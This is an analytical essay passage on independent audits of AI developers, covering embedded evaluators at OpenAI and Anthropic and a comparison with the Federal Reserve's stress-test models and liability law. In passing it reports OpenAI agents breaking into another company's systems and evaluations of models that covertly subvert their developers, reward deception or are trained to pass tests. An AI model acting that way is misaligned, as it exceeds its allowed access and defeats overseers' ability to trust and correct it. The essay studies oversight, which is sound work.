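Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of only checking whether the company met the ones it chose. For example, the lowest possible answer in Anthropic's staff survey covered every probability below 50 per cent, but an auditor who only checked that Anthropic had carried out the survey as planned could still have approved it. Auditors who set their own criteria can also keep some of them secret, so that a developer can't train an AI model to pass. The developer could still correct factual errors before publication, but not change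 the conclusions.

Some of the paper's contributors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, organisations that assess AI developers. They stand to benefit from more auditing, but they know better than most people what developers refuse to show.

### Short visits and prior approval

Before 2026, outsiders mostly tested AI models without working inside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with these testers. Testers had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The outputs of unreleased models were confidential, as were any findings testers obtained by using those models. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers couldn't freely tell readers about these restrictions.

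OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it approved several reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. It offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the results. That rule prevents OpenAI from using payment to reward favourable results, but an assessor may still soften a report in the hope of being invited back.

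Assessors have also had little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four working days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

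Hitachi-GE couldn't have hurried its reviewers in the same way, because it needed the British regulator's acceptance.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

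OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose any redactions. A reader of the summary therefore can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI removed. The two organisations said they hadn't intended the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent and expected more openness in future. They also hadn't verified the changes OpenAI said it had made in response, as doing so would have required a return visit.

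More documents are of limited use to assessors who have no time to read them. A separate investigation examined the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this as a weakness of the investigation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators had acknowledged this weakness themselves.

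### Accenture at Anthropic

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will test AI models and safeguards, assess whether the models behave as intended, and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Their access should be "comparable to an employee's", so they can watch models in training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff. They can also report incidents.

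These were intentions, and Anthropic said it was still working out many of the details. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings, so the announcement is hard to compare with a signed contract that spells out redactions. The announcement also sets no fixed end date, although Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

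Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic has said that in the long term the money should come from a pool or from governments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator: AI developers shouldn't own or govern it, it shouldn't have other significant business with them, and its pay shouldn't depend on its findings.

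Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025. If Accenture publicly reported that Anthropic had broken its safety commitments, it could lose both its evaluation fees and its income from selling Anthropic's products to other companies. Accenture may well resist that pressure, but readers can't see whether it does.

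METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, and it has discussed taking part in Anthropic's programme with its own funding. But it disclosed that it gets some free computing power when it uses the companies' products, and that its access to unreleased AI models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and employees.

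Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the industry. If he is right, disclosure is the best remedy for personal ties for now. Financial ties are easier to remove. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developers could use it to choose and pay each assessor. This would also stop an operator from picking the most optimistic of several consultants.

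### The four agreements of November

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Amodei on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations and said the agreements also supported its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
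| Apollo Research | Whether AI models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase; OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
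| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about AI models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside AI models during training | First phase | Lessons and findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI has a standing offer to pay assessors, so it may fund some of this work, though not METR's if METR keeps to its policy. Goodfire is closest to a contractor, because its main task is to help OpenAI monitor and correct training. thezvi relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

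METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it proposed in October. Under that proposal, assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR can still set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the selected run.

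Apollo published the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training didn't give AI models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out attempts to do so, that models haven't made such attempts in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind them. OpenAI will provide the relevant code and data, the results of reinforcement learning runs, and earlier versions of the AI models for Apollo to question.

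OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It promised not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. Apollo would struggle to enforce that promise, because it can't easily tell whether the reason for withholding a document is genuine without seeing the document.

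The publication rules are more generous than the summer pilot's. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but again it can't redact a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI gives it incomplete records, Apollo can at least warn readers not to treat its report as an endorsement.

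Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but the most valuable information an employee can offer may not be written down anywhere.

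### Employee-like access

The signed terms give outsiders much less access than an employee has. Only two of the four organisations seem to be able to talk to staff, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Apollo can talk freely only to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx made these criticisms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which a list of approved contacts makes less likely.

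All four agreements also leave out what thezvi sees as an embedded evaluator's main job, which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic did include this kind of check in its plan for Accenture.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements can be true, and the agreements offer more than the 2025 contracts did, but they are still not what Altman promised.

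In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI wasn't giving assessors the access it had committed to. He wrote that the company had interpreted the entire scope of the evaluation as one AI model's reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer. Chen said the assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with its transcripts and monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

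If OpenAI claims that its training didn't encourage subversion, one bad training run is enough to refute the claim, so it matters which part of the training Apollo sees. Suppose a developer has done ten runs and one of them rewarded deception. An assessor who sees one run, chosen at random, has a 90 per cent chance of missing the bad one, and a developer that knew which run was bad could make sure the assessor missed it. A clean result from the largest run would support a claim about that run, not about the company's training in general, though OpenAI can answer that the largest run is a sensible place to start because a problem there could matter most. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

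### The dismissals

Around the beginning of October, between Altman's promise and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him orally he was dismissed for how he communicated with it, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes their accounts, along with Wang's warning that people would now be afraid to speak.

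OpenAI disputed this. It said it hadn't dismissed the three for raising safety concerns, and that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes the company as saying it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The three had published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and protect open discussion with them, and the company said it agreed with these recommendations.

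OpenAI hasn't publicly described the breach in enough detail for outsiders to decide which account is right. Whichever is right, an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, and may tell an assessor as little as possible. Written rules about what approved staff may share would help both the staff and the company.

All three researchers criticised the November agreements as a retreat. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already made a public commitment. The three are former employees in a dispute with the company, so they aren't neutral, but the published terms support their main point.

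### Secrecy

AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. This is a reasonable fear, since assessors may work for several developers and a single technique can be worth a lot of money. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies in other industries routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories under carefully controlled terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system analyse it and pass on only the results.

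Such measures restrict what an assessor can take away. The devices in the summer pilot did too, because researchers could read OpenAI's code on them but couldn't take them out of the building. A list of approved staff and a ban on reading Slack instead restrict what the assessor can learn. A developer that is mainly worried about leaks could rely more on controlled devices, confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before an assessor joins a rival. Some risk would remain because assessors can remember ideas, but so can employees who leave for a competitor.

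### What an audit needs and what an independent model needs

An auditor can work under a fairly narrow contract if it gives complete access to everything within its scope. To check whether the operator of the imaginary plant may multiply 0.01 by 0.05, the auditor needs the test records for both safeguards, the wiring diagrams and access to the engineers who assumed that the safeguards fail independently. An independent modeller can't list the necessary documents in advance, because part of the work is to find accidents that the operator missed. Under a contract limited to the two safeguards, the modeller would not find the fire that destroys both.

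| | An audit needs | An independent model also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The full argument and the evidence for each claim | Records that the developer didn't use in its argument, including incidents |
| Staff | The people who produced the evidence | Anyone who might know about a missed scenario |
| Tests | Freedom to question, repeat and vary the developer's tests | Its own tests on unreleased AI models, with and without safeguards |
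| Time | Enough to follow up the answers | Regular access as the AI models change |
| Publication | Its disagreements and what it couldn't check | Its estimate, with enough of the inputs for someone else to repeat the calculation |

Apollo says that a truly independent evaluator needs the same access as an employee, including all useful data, logs and documents, even if the developer would rather hide something unfavourable. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI models can do. If an AI model does well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down, outsiders can tell only from the training records whether the developer had trained it for that test. An auditor needs those records to judge how much a good score shows. A modeller needs them too, and must also estimate how the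 AI model will behave in situations the test left out.

A modeller needs records of failures and successes more than an auditor does. An auditor can object to the developer's estimate of a 2 per cent chance of misuse in the hospital example without proposing another figure. To replace that estimate, a modeller has to know how many groups have attempted misuse, how many the developer blocked and how many it may have missed. A list of approved staff and one training run wouldn't provide those numbers.

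Redaction also does more damage to an independent model than to an audit. An auditor can tell the public that one step of the argument lacks evidence without revealing the secret document that showed it. If a modeller publishes a risk of 1 in 100 but has to remove two of the three inputs, outsiders can't check the multiplication or the missing inputs. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the board, the executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary to the public. A regulator planning to base a decision on the modeller's figure would need the full report.

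Apollo's agreement could support an audit of its four claims if OpenAI interprets the scope generously. It is too narrow to support a model of the company's risks because it covers only agreed claims, selected AI models and fixed periods. The employee-like access that Altman promised would have come much closer to supporting such a model.

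## Who can require a review and who answers for the result

Apollo can't force OpenAI to hand over a document because it has only a contract to rely on. A regulator with legal powers can demand documents, and some regulators also base their decisions on their own risk models. The US Federal Reserve, for example, uses its own models to help set how much capital each of the largest American banks must have. The banks went to court for the right to see and challenge those models.

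### How the Fed's models set a bank's capital

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress told the Fed to test regularly whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed writes the hypothetical recession, which in the 2026 test had unemployment rising to 10 per cent, house prices falling by 30 per cent and commercial property prices falling by 39 per cent (Federal Reserve, 2026). The banks supply detailed data on their loans and securities, and the Fed uses 21 component models to project each bank's revenue, losses and capital over nine quarters.

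The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule, explains the calculations. For most kinds of loan, the loss in each quarter is:

probability of default × share of the loan lost after a default × amount owed

If 5 per cent of borrowers default and the bank loses 40 per cent of what each one owes, a $10 billion portfolio loses $200 million. The Fed adds up the losses, sets them against revenue and calculates the bank's stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of its minimum capital:

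buffer = capital ratio at the start − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Each term is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 12 to 8.5 per cent in the Fed's projection, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent. Its buffer is 4 per cent, or $20 billion if its risk-weighted assets are $500 billion. If the bank's own model projected a fall only to 9.5 per cent, the same formula would give $15 billion, but the bank would still need $20 billion.

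The formula for a bank's capital requirement uses the Fed's projection of how far the bank's capital would fall, not the bank's own. This is stricter than the Basel output floor, which lets a bank's own model lower its requirement up to a point. The largest banks must also run stress tests with their own models, and supervisors use the results to judge how well each bank plans its capital.

The Federal Reserve's models rely partly on banks' own estimates. Its rules allow this where data are insufficient, and it uses a bank's estimates of how sensitive its trading positions are to market movements. The Fed checks such estimates through examinations and comparisons. If a bank's data are too poor to use, the Fed assigns a high loss rate, for example one at the 90th percentile of its projections for other banks, which gives banks a reason to keep good records. An AI regulator could adopt a similar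 rule for a developer that can't say how many attempts at misuse its monitoring has missed.

### Why part of the models stayed secret

For years the Fed described its models without publishing them in full. In 2019 it decided to reveal more, including some important equations, the main variables, and projected loss rates for groups of loans. It also published portfolios of hypothetical loans with the losses its models projected for them, so outsiders could compare the results with their own estimates. It withheld the remaining details and explained why in the Federal Register (2019), the US government's official journal.

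The main one was that a bank could use the details to improve its result without becoming safer. Suppose two types of loan would each really lose 8 per cent in a severe recession, but the Fed's model gives 6 per cent for type A and 10 per cent for type B. A bank with $100 billion to lend can change its projected loss just by switching between them:

| | Half in each type | All in type A |
|---|---|---|
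| Loss in the Fed's model | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| Real loss | $8 billion | $8 billion |

If other banks read the same document, they may buy type A loans too. A shock to those loans would then hurt all of them at once, so the published error would make the banking system more fragile. The Fed also worried about a "model monoculture", in which banks copied its models instead of learning to find their own risks, and so missed dangers specific to their business.

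The Fed proposed these disclosures for public comment in December 2017. One commenter cited a historical study of another stress test, run by the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which regulated the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The commenter said that fully disclosing the model had made that test ineffective. Others wanted the Fed to publish everything because they thought public criticism would make the models more accurate. The Fed accepted that academics might help improve the models. It refused to give the banks extra details because its practice was to tell them nothing about the test that it didn't also tell the public.

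### The lawsuit and the new rules

In December 2024 bank trade groups, including the American Bankers Association, the Ohio Bankers League and the Bank Policy Institute, sued the Fed in an Ohio federal court (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025). They argued that the Fed's stress-test models and scenarios in effect set binding requirements, so the Fed should have sought public comment on them as it would for a rule. The Fed had just announced that it would seek comment on major changes to the tests, citing an "evolving legal landscape", a phrase it repeated in a later statement (Federal Reserve, 2025).

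On 24 October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to propose publishing its stress test models. The documentation contains the equations, variables and coefficients, the limitations of each model, and the alternatives the staff considered. Each year the Fed would publish updated documentation and seek comments on the scenarios and any material changes to the models. It would answer substantive comments on a model change before making it. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, had complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", according to National Mortgage News' *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

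Governor Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, repeated the Fed's old arguments about gaming and added several of his own. He warned, for example, that banks could buy temporary hedges that reduce their losses in the test but that they couldn't realistically maintain in a crisis. He also objected that the Fed had published the models while still asking whether to publish them, since it could not "un-disclose" them afterwards.

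The Fed also proposed changes to the models themselves. Barr calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion across the banks. A proposed change to the model of banks' revenue would have largely offset this increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

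Because public comment took time, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided in February 2026 to keep every bank's existing buffer until 2027, when it could use models that took account of the comments. It still ran the test that summer. All 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements despite more than $708 billion in projected loan losses, but the results did not change any bank's requirement. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation he had predicted. He had a point, because a bank that had taken on more risk since the previous test got no larger buffer for it. The delay is weaker evidence that the models will stagnate permanently, since it lasts one year and allows a new process to be introduced.

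The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They are largely similar to the proposals (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*). The first rule covers the annual comments and sets out the models for the 2027 test. Starting in 2028, the second rule requires the Fed to average a bank's last two results.

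The Fed expects the rules to cut year-to-year swings in the buffers by about half without materially changing total capital. Averaging would do much of this because each new two-year average replaces only one of the two results, so it changes by half the difference between the new result and the one that drops out. If a bank's result jumps from 3 to 5 per cent and stays there, its buffer rises to 4 per cent in the first year and 5 per cent in the second. This gives the bank time to adjust, but for the first year its buffer is below the Fed's latest estimate.

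Barr dissented again, saying the rules would significantly weaken the test. On 3 December the trade groups told the Ohio court they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

### A secret model and a published one

An operator can't show that the regulator's model is wrong without knowing the model's assumptions. The owner of an American nuclear plant who disputes a safety rating may argue that the plant's staff could have started a pump by hand. The owner can argue this only because it knows what the regulator assumed about the staff. A bank that saw only its total projected loss would have nothing so specific to dispute, even if the Fed had misclassified a whole category of its loans.

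A published risk model is less reliable the more easily operators can exploit it. Nuclear operators can't easily rebuild a plant to suit the regulator's fault tree, and if they add a real fire barrier, the plant is safer. Banks can swap one loan portfolio for another much faster. AI developers can probably exploit a published model at least as easily as banks, because they can train an AI model to pass a published test without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

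Public comment can also bias the Fed's models, an effect Barr called a "one-way ratchet". Banks point out where the models overstate their losses and stay silent where the models understate them. Suppose a model has five errors that each add 0.2 percentage points to a bank's buffer and five that each subtract 0.2 points, so the errors cancel out. If comments lead the Fed to correct three of the errors that raise the buffer and none that lower it, the buffer falls by 0.6 points, or $3 billion for the bank in the example, even though each correction was justified.

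The Fed can prevent this only if somebody looks for the other errors as hard as the banks look for the ones they want corrected. The Fed's staff and academics can do so, but the banks have the most money at stake. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, commented on the proposal in a joint letter with five other business groups (SIFMA, 2026), while people who would suffer in a banking crisis have no comparable organisation.

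Several compromises reduce the problem. The hypothetical loans of 2019 let outsiders examine what the models do without seeing every equation, though a determined bank could still infer a good deal from enough examples. Under the final rules, the Fed will also apply two different market shocks to banks that trade heavily and count the larger loss, which makes a hedge against only one shock less useful.

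Barr preferred to set capital requirements separately instead of calculating them directly from stress test results by formula. His plan, described in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025), would also tailor them more closely to each bank. Banks would gain less by gaming the test, but supervisors would have more discretion, which banks also find hard to challenge. The Bank Policy Institute told Banking Dive that his approach was poor policy and inconsistent with the law. For nearly the opposite reason, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the Fed's plan to average results, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

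For AI, a regulator could publish the structure of its risk model, such as the three terms in the hospital example, along with its reasons for each value. It could keep the test questions secret and replace them often. A developer could then dispute the assumption that misuse will occur in 20 per cent of years, but couldn't train its AI model on the answers. If the developer thought the secret questions were unfair, an independent panel could inspect them in confidence.

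### What the law allows for AI

No AI regulator yet sets a numerical limit and decides with its own risk model whether a developer meets it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the necessary powers. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents it has obtained aren't enough to show whether the developer has met its legal duties. It can also investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale harms that the most capable AI models could cause. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the AI model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

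The first of these powers covers compliance. The second is broad enough for the Commission's experts to test the developer's risk model or make an independent assessment, because it doesn't confine them to the developer's scenarios. After an adverse finding, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the AI model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release, so the experts may well examine the AI model only after it is already in use.

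The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, fills part of this gap. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their AI models for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its AI model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators supply measurements for the developer's risk model, and their results may contradict it. The developer still judges whether the risk is acceptable, so an adverse finding stops a release only if the developer agrees with it or the Commission steps in.

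American states have mostly started by requiring disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on developers' published safety frameworks and their reports of serious incidents. The state can punish developers who break these rules, but the Act doesn't set up independent assessments or outside audits of risk models, so it creates no auditor whose findings could delay a release.

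Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can catch a developer that has ignored its own safety rules, but how far it tests the risk model depends on the audit criteria. If the auditor only compares the developer's conduct with its written framework, a bad estimate in that framework will pass. A developer that releases an AI model in March, after an audit in January, has up to ten months before the next one, so an annual audit alone can't hold back a release.

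Two California bills deal with the auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state before doing audits that state law requires, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. It would improve audits of any kind, but it would not require one or let the auditor stop a release. SB 813, in its original form, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. These organisations could assess both compliance and whether a developer had reduced its risks enough. A developer could release its system without a certificate, but it would not get the legal protection that came with one.

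Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord of September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to press reports. An audit of internal controls mainly checks whether a company follows its procedures, although an auditor could ask to test the risk model too. The accord isn't enforceable in court, so a company can still release an AI model after a bad audit. Nobody can use the proposed FRONTIER Act to require an audit or an independent assessment, or to ban a release, unless it becomes law.

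### Does an approved audit protect the developer?

SB 813 offered developers a defence in court if their system was certified when it injured someone or damaged property. Supporters of this idea argue that developers will volunteer for demanding audits only if they get something in return. They also think specialists can judge a safeguard better before an accident than a jury can afterwards, when the danger looks obvious.

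Critics answer that a developer would look for the most lenient certifier and then have less reason to improve. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, an expected harm of $20 million a year. A new safeguard would halve that chance and cost $8 million a year. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would save $10 million a year on average and should buy the safeguard, but one with a complete defence would save nothing. If victims could overcome the defence half the time, the developer would save $5 million a year on average, still less than the safeguard costs.

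Liability without a shield doesn't guarantee the right decision either. If the developer has only $5 billion to pay claims, the safeguard again saves it just $5 million a year, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. Supporters of audits can fairly say that a regulator should require the safeguard in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. That is a reason to give audits the power to stop a release, but not a reason to cancel claims the developer could afford to pay when it passes an audit.

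Under existing law, official approval generally doesn't fully protect a company from liability. American courts usually accept compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but a claimant can still argue that a careful company would have done more. Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965 goes further, making the site operator liable for nuclear damage up to a limit, even if it was not at fault. The operator can't avoid this liability on the grounds that the Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted its safety case.

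An AI audit could count as evidence in the same way, and its weight should depend on what the auditor saw. Suppose a developer tells its auditor that testers got past a safeguard in 2 of 100 attempts but leaves out another trial in which they succeeded 30 times. The audit should then carry no weight as evidence about that safeguard. If the auditor had every record and still accepted the 2 per cent figure, the developer has a stronger argument that it acted reasonably, though its own staff may have known something the records didn't show.

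### Does a regulator answer for its own model?

People who want the operator to keep its own risk model fear that replacing it would let the operator blame the regulator. Barr similarly expected that once the Fed's models were public, banks would put less effort into finding their own risks and more into passing the Fed's test, and would hold less capital above the required amount. Both changes could happen without any legal transfer of responsibility, because bank managers may stop examining risks that the Fed has already assessed.

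The operator usually remains legally responsible, and an injured person will find it hard to make an American regulator pay for a poor estimate. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a shareholder of a failed savings institution sued over the way federal regulators had supervised it. The Supreme Court held that the government was immune where its officials had used judgement based on public policy. Choosing between a pessimistic and an optimistic failure rate would often be this kind of judgement.

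The immunity has limits. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family's case continue because the family alleged that the government had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving the safety data its own rules required. An AI regulator might therefore be immune from a claim that it should have estimated the chance of misuse at 20 per cent instead of 2, but not from a claim that it skipped a test the law required it to run.

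Regulators face more pressure to loosen a strict model than to tighten a lenient one. A bank that thinks the Fed's model is too strict can take the Fed to court, as the trade groups did, and the case may change the rules even if no judge decides it. Someone who loses a job because the model was too lenient has little chance of holding the Fed to account. An AI developer could challenge an exaggerated risk estimate in much the same way, while the people endangered by an estimate that was too low might not know it existed.

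A regulator can take responsibility for its errors without paying damages. It can compare its predictions with what happens, publish where it overestimated or underestimated the risk, and appoint a team to argue that its model is too lenient. It can also require the operator to submit its own estimate before seeing the regulator's and to explain any large difference. The operator then needs staff who understand the risk, as an intelligent customer does, and can't claim after an accident that it never had to think about the risk.
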